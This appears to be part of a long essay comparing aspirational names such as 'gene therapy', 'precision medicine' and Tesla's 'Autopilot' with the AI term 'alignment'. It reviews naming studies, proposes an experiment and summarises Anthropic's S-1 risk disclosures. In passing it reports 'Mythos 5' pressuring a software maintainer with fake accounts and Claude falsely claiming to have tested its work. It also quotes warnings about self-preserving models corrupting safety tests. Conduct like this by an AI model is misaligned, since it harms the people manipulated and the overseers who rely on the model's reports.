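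This is good evidence of what researchers wrote, but it doesn't tell us what participants would have believed if the wording had been different. There is also reason to think the misconception would have arisen even with a better name. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, trace the idea to interviews with psychiatric patients who had confused research with treatment. Those interviews were published in 1982, eight years before the first gene therapy trial, so the word "therapy" in "gene therapy" did not contribute to the patients' confusion.

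According to *Uncertain benefit*, half of the lead researchers in early gene transfer trials also said they expected direct medical benefit for their own participants. Many trials had doctors enrol their own patients, and *Genetic Research as Therapy* (1998) quotes a US government report that found "an inherent conflict of interest" in this practice. A patient who hears about a study from their own doctor has a strong reason to think of it as care, whatever its title.

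### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited disease in which ammonia builds up in the blood. Diet and drugs mostly controlled it. On 13 September 1999 he became the 18th participant in the Pennsylvania trial and the second to receive the highest dose. He died four days later of a massive immune reaction to the virus. His was the first death that doctors attributed directly to gene transfer.

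Gelsinger seems to have understood that he was volunteering for other people's benefit, and Steinbrook's account gives little support for the idea that the word "therapy" misled him. The trial's official title used the words "Gene Transfer", and the researchers explained in the consent form that they were studying safety and did not expect long-term improvement. Gelsinger's father recalled him saying that at worst he might die and help doctors save sick babies, though a grieving parent's memory can't establish how well Gelsinger understood the trial.

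The ethics reviewers had taken the danger of false hope seriously. The researchers first planned to enrol dying newborns, who had the most to gain. They switched to adults with mild disease, partly because these adults could decide more freely than the parents of a dying child. This made consent more meaningful but put fairly healthy people at risk.

The US government blamed mainly a failure to disclose. Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005), a reprint of the Justice Department's announcement, lists the allegations: earlier participants had suffered toxic effects that should have stopped the study, the researchers had misrepresented these results to regulators, and the consent form had left out some foreseeable harms. The university and a children's hospital each paid a little over $500,000. They and the three researchers denied wrongdoing.

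Alan Milstein, the Gelsinger family's lawyer, also blamed the name. Katsnelson's *Fixing gene therapy trials* quotes him calling it "a misrepresentation" and preferring "gene transfer, that may or may not provide any therapy". He complained that the consent form left out the deaths of monkeys in earlier experiments and compared gene therapy to a taxi delivering a healthy gene. The taxi comparison has the same fault as the name, since it describes what happens when everything works. But leaving out the monkey deaths matters more, and a different name would not have corrected that.

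Paul Gelsinger later made a broader complaint. *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public’s trust* quotes him as saying that research subjects really want "to be able to trust the system".

### What became of "gene transfer"?

In a short blog post, *Why not call it Gene Therapy?* (2008), the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argued for "gene transfer" over "gene therapy" because the former term was "based less on aspiration than fact". By his count, researchers had firmly established a benefit for at most two such procedures. He thought "gene therapy" could mislead even experts who did not follow the field closely. He admitted that nobody would naturally say a patient "received gene transfer for her disease", but called this a compromise people would have to live with.

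"Gene transfer" mostly did not replace "gene therapy". Ethicists and official reviewers used "gene transfer" for the procedure, while companies, journalists and the field's own professional society kept "gene therapy". James Wilson, who led the research behind the Pennsylvania trial, used both terms in his 2005 statement about the settlement, describing his work designing "gene transfer vectors for gene therapy". Having one name for the method and another for the purpose is sensible, but it left the original name in place wherever patients were likely to encounter it.

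Neither term seems to have swayed regulators much. The NIH set up a committee on recombinant DNA in 1974, long before the first trial. Steinbrook explains that the government watched this research unusually closely partly because people feared that altered DNA might cause infections or harm the environment. After Gelsinger's death, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) increased its inspections of gene therapy researchers.

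Decades of experience later reduced the worry. In a report quoted by The Scientist, a US Institute of Medicine panel concluded that gene transfer research "no longer stands alone" as a new technology that might need extra oversight. On this evidence, regulators based their expectations first on feared harms, then on actual harms, and then on a long record of trials. The FDA now defines gene therapy as a technique that modifies genes "to treat or cure disease". That definition includes the goal, but a company still has to show that its product works before selling it.

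### The therapies arrive

Varmus told the American Society of Gene Therapy in mid-1999 that the 1995 panel had been needed to "recalibrate expectations". Strickland, who reported the speech for BioWorld, wrote that the field had responded with more basic research and more restraint. Gelsinger died about three months after the speech.

Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025) attributes years of delay to the scepticism that followed the death. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* describes another setback in later trials for inherited immune disorders, in which five patients developed leukaemia and one of them died, because the vector had inserted the new gene next to a gene that can cause cancer.

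Those immune disorder trials were also among the first successes. In *Gene transfer lost in translation*, the introduction to a later book, Kimmelman wrote that for a few such diseases gene transfer had "finally earned the title of gene therapy". He had objected to the name while the evidence was missing and accepted it for individual diseases when the evidence came, which is an unusually fair way to treat a name that describes a goal.

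*Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) traces gene therapy from a White House event in June 2000 to the approved products. At that event, President Clinton celebrated the first draft of the human genome and looked forward to a time when children would know cancer "only as a constellation of stars". The first US approval came in 2017, for Kymriah, a treatment for a form of leukaemia. Others followed for a type of inherited blindness and for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of infancy. By 2023 the total was 22, or more than 100 if related cell and RNA treatments were included.

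Gene therapy did eventually work for some people, 27 years after the first trial, but not for those with Gelsinger's disease, ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency. *Genetic Therapy Approaches for Ornithine Transcarbamylase Deficiency* (Seker Yilmaz and Gissen, 2023) describes a liver transplant as still the only cure. The name "gene therapy" covers both a licensed drug that saves infants and an experiment that may do nothing, so the drug's success makes the experiment sound more promising than its own results do.

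Working treatments did not make newspaper coverage of gene therapy more realistic. Hilberg and colleagues read 176 articles published in six British and American newspapers between January 2020 and April 2023. Coverage was consistently positive, and critical voices were hard to find even though the treatments were extremely expensive and nobody knew how long their effects would last. In eight of the articles, journalists applied the term "gene therapy" to other products, such as antibodies and vaccines. Newspapers are a limited guide to what patients believe, but in this coverage success seems to have started a new round of hope, which doesn't fit the familiar story that hype gives way to disappointment and then to good sense.

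*More than one and less than many*, a review of first trials of cell and gene therapies in children, still describes the therapeutic misconception, in which people mistake research for treatment, as a serious threat to informed consent.

### A personal treatment for everyone

Much of what doctors call personalised medicine consists of putting patients in the right group. For example, if a drug works well against tumours with a certain mutation, doctors test patients for that mutation and give the same drug to everyone who has it.

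European officials chose the name "personalised medicine" knowing that it described an ambition. Erikainen and Chan (2019), in *Contested futures*, report that an advisory group to the European Commission preferred it to the alternatives because it "best reflects the ultimate goal" of fitting treatment to an individual's profile. More than €3 billion of EU funding went to research under the label.

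That sum shows how large a programme with an aspirational name can grow, but it isn't evidence that the name attracted the money. The EU began funding this research in 2007, eight years before the Commission settled on a definition. Governments wanted to use cheap genome sequencing and large collections of health data, and would probably have paid for much the same work under another name.

Critics in biomedical journals objected that the name "personalized medicine" described something the methods could not do. Erikainen and Chan quote one who found it "catchy but misleading". After reviewing the literature, Schleidgen and colleagues concluded that "tailoring means no more than stratification", or sorting patients into groups. They proposed that a definition should not go beyond what the technology can deliver, a rule that would be useful well outside medicine.

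Erikainen and Chan are uneasy about this rule because Schleidgen and colleagues took their definition from biomedical papers alone and dismissed other uses of the word as misuse. That gives scientists the sole right to decide what a public programme is for. The objection is reasonable about goals, because patients and governments are entitled to want more than present methods can provide. It is weaker as a defence of the name, because we can leave the goal to democratic decision and still ask for a name that describes the method.

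Patients understand the word in a way neither side intended. In the few surveys that Erikainen and Chan could find, people thought personalised medicine mainly meant having a doctor who knows them and taking part in decisions about their care. Genetics played little part in their understanding. These people have pictured a different technology more than they have overestimated the real one, so even a perfect genetic test would disappoint them.

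In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby, who had a disease closely related to Gelsinger's, with a gene-editing drug made for that child's own mutation. Schleidgen and colleagues had regarded treatment designed for one individual as impossible in practice, a claim that is now too strong. One such case doesn't make the ordinary practice of sorting patients any more personal, but it is a reason not to assume that the goal in a technology's name can never be reached.

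### "Stratified", then "precision"

The World Health Organization and the UK's Academy of Medical Sciences favoured the more accurate term "stratified medicine". Erikainen and Chan report that when British researchers tried it on lay people, many found it obscure, and it reminded them of class and racial divisions. Young people in particular thought of racial profiling. The researchers concluded that it might be the wrong term for talking to the public, but they did not want to go back to "personalised" either, because that could raise hopes nobody could meet.

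In a 2011 report, the US National Research Council chose the term "precision medicine" over "personalized medicine", explaining that people were "less likely" to take it to mean a different treatment for every patient. The committee used "precision" to mean a more exact division of diseases into types. Its co-chair, Charles Sawyers, said it had spent considerable time on the choice.

The Council's careful definition of precision medicine lasted about four years. In January 2015 President Obama launched the Precision Medicine Initiative with $215 million, and the White House described its aim as "individualized care". Obama remarked that some people called it personalised medicine. Researchers also began to define precision medicine as treatment aimed at the needs of individual patients, the meaning the Council had tried to avoid. The FDA received $10 million of the money to develop new ways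 of evaluating such products, so in this case a regulator did begin to prepare for what had been promised.

This is the best evidence in any of these histories about whether renaming helps, and it is discouraging. Unlike "gene transfer", the new name caught on, but the people who adopted it still wanted to promise individual treatment, so they made the same promise under the new name.

Erikainen and Chan also mention a name that seems to have been chosen to attract support. The study of how genes affect a person's response to drugs was already called pharmacogenetics. The sociologist Adam Hedgecoe showed how the newer term "pharmacogenomics" helped researchers win over policymakers and funders by borrowing the excitement around "genomics". This comes closer than the €3 billion to showing that a label affected funding, because Hedgecoe studied how people used the word. But his work concerns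 what those people were trying to do, and we would need a funder's decision under the older name to know how much they gained.

### A procedure called UNDERSTAND

The best-known criticism in computing of naming things after goals came from an AI researcher, Drew McDermott, in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers can name the parts of a program anything they like without changing what the program does. McDermott complained that his colleagues chose names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". He suggested that someone who had written a procedure called UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether they could still persuade anyone that it understood something.

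Changing the label doesn't change how the program runs, so if the case that it understands becomes weaker, that case depended partly on the label. McDermott also relabeled the General Problem Solver, a famous program of the late 1950s that solved puzzles by choosing steps that reduced the difference between the current position and the goal. He thought it should have had a less exciting name, "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

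McDermott worried mainly that such names misled the programmer, which is a different concern from the one about patients and consent forms. A researcher who works daily on something called UNDERSTAND may stop asking whether it understands anything, and may then make promises to others in good faith.

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, similarly argues that when a model scores well on a multiple-choice test, present-day researchers should report the score and not announce that the model understands language. This is a sound rule about wording, but Thais's own examples show how quickly such criticism can become outdated. Thais contrasts claims that self-driving cars were nearly ready with the handful of prototypes on public roads. Waymo's driverless cars now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week, although the claims made in 2015 and 2017 were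 still wrong about the date.

### Did the names cause the AI winters?

AI researchers use the term "AI winter" for a period when funders lose faith in the field and funding falls. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) dates the two usual examples to the mid-1970s and the early 1990s. In the popular account, researchers promised thinking machines, failed to build them, and lost their funding.

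The name "artificial intelligence" cannot by itself explain why money left the field in one year and returned in another, because the name stayed the same. Researchers coined it in 1955, and the field has used it through two booms, two collapses and the much larger boom of recent years. McDermott's essay couldn't have set off the first collapse either, because it came three years after the report that did most of the damage in Britain.

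The mathematician James Lighthill wrote that report for the British research council in 1973. He argued that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised, and that methods which worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew far too fast. His complaints were about explicit promises and performance. In the United States, Congress had meanwhile pressed the military, a major funder of AI, to pay only for research with a clear military use. Galanos likewise finds that funders wanted industrial and military applications more than artificial minds, and that academic rivalry, personal interests and international competition also played a part.

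The second collapse followed a boom in "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Many ran on specialized computers, and in the late 1980s cheaper general-purpose machines destroyed the market for those computers. The systems were also expensive to update. Companies that had bought one knew how well it worked and did not need to judge it by its name.

Names may still have contributed indirectly. A name like "General Problem Solver" could have made researchers too confident, leading them to make rash promises and funders to punish them when the promises failed. Each link is plausible, and Galanos counts exaggerated short-term promises among the causes. Many of the 25 British AI specialists Galanos interviewed, mostly between 2017 and 2019, admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding, even though they thought hype could harm their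 research. But they were describing a deliberate tactic, which they could have used whatever their technology was called.

Galanos also doubts that "winter" is the right word, because research on many AI applications continued during the supposed winter and the metaphor implies that downturns must recur on schedule. Some of the work continued under other names. When the British government began spending heavily on computing research again in 1983, part of the money went to "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The new name may have helped useful research continue without the old name's reputation, but it did not make anyone's expectations more accurate.

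### How alignment compares

Gene therapy is the most useful comparison, because one name covered results of very different quality. A licensed treatment for one disease made an untested treatment for another sound closer to ready than it was. The term "alignment" can lead people to make the same mistake. Companies can show that models have become much better at doing what users intend, and listeners may assume the companies have also ruled out dangerous goals.

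The Pennsylvania consent form and the InstructGPT paper were both clear about the limits, but far fewer people read either document than heard the name of the technique it described.

The example of "precision medicine" suggests that if companies replaced "alignment" but still spoke of "human values" alongside the new term, it would soon mean what the old one did. Another risk is that users may take "aligned" to mean that a model is on their side, much as patients took "personalised" medicine to mean having a doctor who knows them.

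In 1995 gene therapy had not clearly helped a single patient, whereas InstructGPT's users could see an improvement on the first day. The name "alignment" therefore had some justification from the start, in the narrow sense of following a user's intent. Gene therapy's slow progress is also a poor guide to how long the rest of alignment will take, because AI research is now moving much faster than medicine did.

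Other differences favor gene therapy. Volunteers in a trial sign a form and know they are in an experiment, but the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured with fake accounts had not agreed to anything. Medicine also has a regulator. A company could call its product a gene therapy, but it could not sell it in the United States until the FDA had seen evidence that it worked.

That evidence was possible because doctors could agree on what counted as success. Kimmelman notes that in haemophilia, a disease in which the blood does not clot properly, raising a clotting protein to as little as 5% of its normal level turns a severe case into a mild one, and that a simple blood test can measure that level. This allowed him to say when "gene transfer" had become "gene therapy". No such test exists for alignment with human values or the absence of dangerous goals, so a critic who wanted to treat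 "alignment" as fairly as Kimmelman treated "gene therapy" would not yet know what result would justify the term.

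## Does a name change what ordinary people expect of a system?

Researchers have tested on a small scale how a system's name affects expectations by changing only the name, both for decision software and, in a survey, for driver assistance. In both cases, people expected more of the system under some names than under others. There is much less evidence on how names affect what people do.

### Ten names for decision software

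*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments, mostly with people in the UK. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms for software that makes or supports decisions, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". About 40 people saw each term, with no explanation of what the software did.

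The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the software seemed and 18% in how capable it seemed. On a five-point scale of capability, "computer" scored 4.23, "artificial intelligence" 4.01 and "sophisticated statistical model" 3.44. People were also more willing to attribute intentions, beliefs and other signs of a mind to "artificial intelligence" than to most of the other terms, although the average rating of 2.39 was still sceptical.

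These differences disappeared when the same people judged whether the software would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. Ratings varied a great deal between tasks, but no term's ratings differed significantly from those for "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues suspect that when people compare software with a person, they take every term to mean "not a human".

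The second experiment used two short stories from a study by Min Kyung Lee. In one, a system tells a factory worker, Chris, which machine part to check. In the other, it evaluates Chris's performance at a call centre from recorded calls. Each of the 622 participants read one story, in which the decision came from either a manager or a system with one of six names, and rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7.

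| Who or what decides | Average trust, assigning work | Average trust, evaluating work |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.38 | 4.61 |
| Computer program | 5.28 | 2.66 |
| Robot | 5.14 | 3.04 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.94 | 2.48 |
| Automated system | 4.86 | 2.77 |
| Algorithm | 4.73 | 3.06 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.60 | 3.67 |

For evaluating work, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence" by 1.19 points, almost one standard deviation. But the same term received the least trust for assigning work. Fairness ratings followed a similar pattern, but a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just showed no effect of the name.

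A repeat of the study would probably find a gap smaller than 1.19, because that figure compares two groups of about 40 people and is the largest of many possible comparisons. The task also mattered more than the name. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.46 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating it. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that names matter most where people are already uneasy about using software. If so, "aligned" might affect what parents think of a chatbot that counsels teenagers but not what they think of one that suggests recipes.

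In the first experiment, people rated the "sophisticated statistical model" among the least capable of the ten, but in the second they trusted it most to judge Chris's work. So a name can raise trust without making a system sound powerful. "Aligned" might do the same, since it describes a model's conduct rather than its abilities.

Lee found that people trust software about as much as a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues also point out that whether they reproduced this finding depended on the term they used. They reproduced it with "computer program" and "robot" but not with the other four terms. But one of those four was "algorithm", the term Lee had used, so something other than the name must explain at least part of the discrepancy, perhaps chance or a different set of participants.

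Nobody in these experiments used the software or had anything to lose by trusting it. The stories also gave almost no information except the name. Langer and colleagues expect the name would matter less if people learned, for example, that the system had been right 95% of the time in tests.

None of the ten terms describes a moral goal. "Fair" does, which makes it closer to "aligned". In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants assessed algorithms for hiring and bail decisions, and viewed an algorithm presented as fair more favourably than a control algorithm. This is evidence for an effect of "aligned" only to the extent that the word "fair" itself, rather than information about how the algorithm treats people, produced the result. A newspaper reader who sees the phrase "aligned model" gets no such information from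 it.

### Is it safe to take your hands off the wheel?

Driver assistance offers a closer parallel, because carmakers choose the names themselves and a driver who expects too much of a system can die. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers. The survey covered five systems then on sale: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name that Audi and Acura shared. All five could steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver had to stay attentive.

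Each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random, with no brand and no description. The interviewers then asked which activities would be safe while the system was running. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published the main results in IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019):

| Activity that drivers thought safe | Autopilot | The other four names |
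|---|---|---|
| Taking hands off the wheel | 48% | 33% or fewer |
| Taking a nap | 6% | 3% |

Many more drivers also thought they could safely read a book, send a text or look at the scenery with "Autopilot" than with the other names. Each name received about 800 sets of answers, so a gap of 15 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. The answers also didn't match how the systems worked. Only Super Cruise didn't warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it watched their eyes instead, yet more people thought hands-free driving was safe with Autopilot.

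This survey is the best evidence that a product's name can make people expect too much. An important weakness is that many drivers had surely heard of Tesla's Autopilot by 2018, even though the interviewers withheld the brands, so part of the gap may reflect Tesla's reputation and advertising. An invented name would have avoided this problem. Up to a third of drivers also thought hands-free driving was safe with one of the other systems, so the name doesn't explain all of the misunderstanding.

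IIHS linked its findings to fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Those crashes show that some people misuse the system, but not why. A driver may start out cautious and relax after months of uneventful trips, whatever the system is called.

Besides its name, what consumers read about a partially automated driving system also affects what they expect of it. Even subtle differences in that information can have a strong influence, according to the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020). In a second IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos of a Mercedes dashboard, and half of them first received a short introduction to its symbols. The introduction helped many of them notice when the car had stopped steering, though they often couldn't explain why it had stopped.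 So a company that keeps a hopeful name could still use a little instruction to correct some of the mistaken beliefs that come with it.

### California against "Autopilot"

Governments have objected to Tesla's names for a decade. Germany's transport regulator considered the word "Autopilot" misleading and asked Tesla to stop using it in advertising (DW, *Germany to Tesla*, 2016). Tesla kept the name and reportedly won a German lawsuit over its marketing (Loveday, *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*, 2022).

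California got further, through its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which accused Tesla of false advertising in 2023. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV accepted the judge's findings but chose a milder penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before it would suspend sales (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

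Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* quotes the judge's finding that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through ambiguity, whereas "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false". "Aligned" is more like "Autopilot", because it is nearly always true in some sense. "Aligned with human values" is a bolder phrase, but it has no test comparable to checking whether a car needs a driver, which anyone can do.

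Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that by 17 February 2026 Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla kept its licences.

Tesla also sued to overturn the finding. It argued that no one could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they do not make the car autonomous, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). Tesla's lawyers complained that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied mainly on one law professor.

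The complaint has some force, because a judge can rule that a name is likely to mislead a reasonable person without anyone measuring how many people it has misled. But Electrek, which is openly hostile to Tesla in this dispute, reports that the company's own poll found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. If that is accurate, the poll damages Tesla's case. It still doesn't show how many of those buyers would have been confused by a plainer name. Teoh's comparison of five names comes closer to showing that.

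In a separate lawsuit, Tesla customers say the company falsely claimed on its website that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October a federal appeals court refused to let thousands of them sue as a group because they could not show that every one of them had seen the claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was false. The drivers have since asked a larger panel of judges to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

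The same difficulty would arise with "alignment", and would probably be worse. Everyone who buys "Full Self-Driving" sees the name on the order, whereas companies use "alignment" in announcements and system cards, which many of their customers never open. Anyone asking whether the word misled a particular user would first have to establish that the user had seen it.

### "Tesla Assisted Driving"

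Tesla stopped using the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe in October 2026, while it was seeking approval for the system from more countries there. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla's European websites now call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", while its US site keeps "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading, because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains responsible for the car.

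Tesla adopted a more modest name in Germany but, as with "precision medicine", kept much the same promise. In *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, the motoring journalist Fred Lambert (2026) compared the new German page with the American one and found that it was a translation with the name changed. Tesla still told Germans that the car would drive them "almost anywhere" under their supervision, and still ended by announcing that the future is autonomous.

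German visitors saw nearly the same Tesla page under two names within a short time, so researchers could have isolated much of the name's effect by surveying visitors before and after the switch. News reports about the change would have complicated the results, since some visitors would have learned why Tesla dropped the old name.

### Seals of approval

A sceptical customer may ignore a product's name because the company chose it, but a certificate from an independent body ought to be more convincing. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser with no information about its quality. A second had an adviser whose processes a reliable agency had certified as unbiased. A third had an adviser with a mathematical proof that it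 would take their investment preferences into account, and a fourth had a certified human adviser who worked remotely.

The certificate and the proof made almost no difference to trust. The main exception was how well participants thought they understood the adviser. Their trust changed substantially when they learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed. They therefore gave more weight to the weaker evidence, since one investment can fail through bad luck, while a mathematical proof covers every possible input.

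Earlier research is mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wischnewski and others in which certification labels for AI also had no effect, but they also cite research on online shops in which seals did increase trust. One explanation is that a label increases trust only when people don't already trust the product enough. If so, the word "aligned" would do little to increase trust in a famous chatbot that someone already uses every day, and more for an unknown one.

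People's stated preferences are a poor guide to how they respond to credentials. In one survey that Tausch and colleagues cite, about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers said that professional designations were very important when choosing an adviser, but the experiment found a much weaker response to credentials.

Some people care who issues a label. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one participant wanted a central authority so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Others accepted self-certification if they could read the criteria and check them. Companies apply the label "aligned" to their own systems, although OpenAI's Model Spec supplies some criteria.

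### Warnings during a conversation

People's experience of using a product can also weaken the effect of its labels. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. Some saw no label, while others saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also explained how this might affect them.

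The plain AI notice had no measurable effect. The strongest warning lowered ratings of the chatbot's answers by 0.14 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen the warning would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen person who had seen no label about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. People who had seen the warnings felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot, and the warnings had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

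This experiment tested warnings, and a reassuring word could work differently. Still, it suggests that a few minutes of pleasant conversation can outweigh an explicit label. It also gives reason to doubt that better disclosure would solve the naming problem, because if a direct warning on the screen barely affects a chatbot's influence, a caveat in a system card is unlikely to do more.

### An experiment on the word "aligned"

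None of these studies used "aligned", "aligned with human values" or "safety-trained" as the label. An experiment that did would not be difficult to run, and it could reuse parts of two recent designs.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave people briefings about AI in either human-like or plain language. It also asked them to describe AI systems in their own words, to see whether they picked up the language they had just read. The same task would show whether people who read about an "aligned" model start using the word.

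*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with 4,927 people, varied the layout of answers as well as their label. One group saw AI-generated answers labelled as such, while another saw generated answers presented as ordinary search results in the layout of a Google search. A test of a name should avoid this by making everything except the name look the same.

Participants could read one of five descriptions of the same chatbot for schools:

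| Description | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| "Aligned with human values" | The strongest common claim |
| "Aligned" | The word without an object |
| "Safety-trained" | Another reassuring name |
| "Trained on paid raters' preferences" | A description of the method |
| No description of the training | A baseline |

Without the baseline, an experimenter who found that people trusted the "aligned" model more could not tell whether the word "aligned" had raised trust or the mention of paid raters had lowered it.

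The questions should cover the different meanings of alignment. Participants could say whether they expect the chatbot to follow a teacher's instructions, whether they expect it to refuse to help a pupil do something cruel, and whether they believe its developers have shown that it has no dangerous goals. Someone who says yes only to the first has probably understood "aligned" in its narrow sense, and the name has not misled them. A separate group should say in their own words what "aligned" means before seeing any description. If most of them don't know, that could explain a finding of no effect.

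To count as a promise, the name must change what people do as well as what they believe. Suppose each participant receives £5 and may spend £1 on a monitor that catches any harmful advice. The experimenter then picks one of the chatbot's conversations at random, and participants without the monitor lose £3 if that conversation contains harmful advice. On average, the monitor is worth buying if the chance of harmful advice is above one in three. The chatbot and its conversations are the same for everyone, so if fewer people buy the monitor when the model is called "aligned", the name has led some people to go without a safeguard.

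A study needs more participants to detect a smaller effect. With about 165 people per description, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 48% and 33% for "Autopilot", at the usual 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting an effect as small as that of the strongest chatbot warning (0.14 standard deviations), it would need about 800 people per description, or 4,000 across all five. A study with 40 people per name, like those of Langer and colleagues, would probably miss an effect that small.

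The experimenter should also let some participants talk to the chatbot before they decide about the monitor. The robo-adviser and flattery experiments both suggest that experience matters much more than labels. If the effect of "aligned" disappears after ten minutes of use, the name is mainly a concern when people choose models for others without trying them, as a head teacher might after reading a brochure.

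Polls on whether the public trusts AI companies can't replace this experiment, because they don't show how many people would trust the companies if nobody had ever used the word "aligned". If 30% of people say they trust the companies, the figure without the word might have been only 25%, or it might have been 35%, because the word reminds people that AI could be misaligned. The polls also measure trust in the companies, and people can distrust a company while relying on its product every day. Low trust would show that the name had not reassured most people, but the name could still have reassured some of those who decide whether a school needs a monitor.

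## What are investors told about alignment, and how do they use it?

Investors have a stronger reason than most people to find out what "aligned" means, because they lose money if they expect too much of a company. They also get a document that ordinary users rarely see, the Form S-1, which US law requires a company to file before it sells shares to the public. It contains a prospectus describing the company's business and risks. Anthropic's, filed on 26 October 2026, is the fullest statement about alignment that an AI company has made to investors under securities law.

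### Why a prospectus is full of warnings

A shareholder who sues over an exaggerated blog post generally has to prove that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly. For a prospectus, however, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over an important untrue statement or a misleading omission, even if the company made an honest mistake. They can also sue the executives who signed the document, the directors and the banks that sold the shares, all of whom can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

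About three weeks before the filing, The State of AI, an online publication, wrote that existential risk had for five years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that talking about it had helped set the company's products apart. Its officers and directors would now have to sign their names to an account of the risks.

Companies list many risks because investors can sue over one that was left out but have little to complain about if a listed risk never materialises. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. But the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, is 50,400 words long, so length alone is weak evidence of alarm.

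Nobody in government checks whether the account investors are given is right. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved the shares or judged the prospectus accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Anthropic had to describe alignment in terms it could defend in court, but it did not have to show anybody that Claude is aligned, whereas the maker of a gene therapy has to prove to a regulator that the therapy works.

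A prospectus also covers only some of the harm a company may cause. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias, when investors needed to know what they could lose. Anthropic's filing therefore described harms to others where they might become a cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone else. That statement would cover harms such as Mythos 5 using fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

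### What Anthropic told shareholders

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that autonomous systems could, through misalignment or self-preserving behaviour, "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The company added that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophe.

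Anthropic also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour in this work could undermine the research, or introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or the training of later models. This could begin with something as ordinary as Claude's false claim to have tested its work from end to end. If a model made a similar claim while building an alignment test, its successor might pass a test that didn't work and then help to build the next test.

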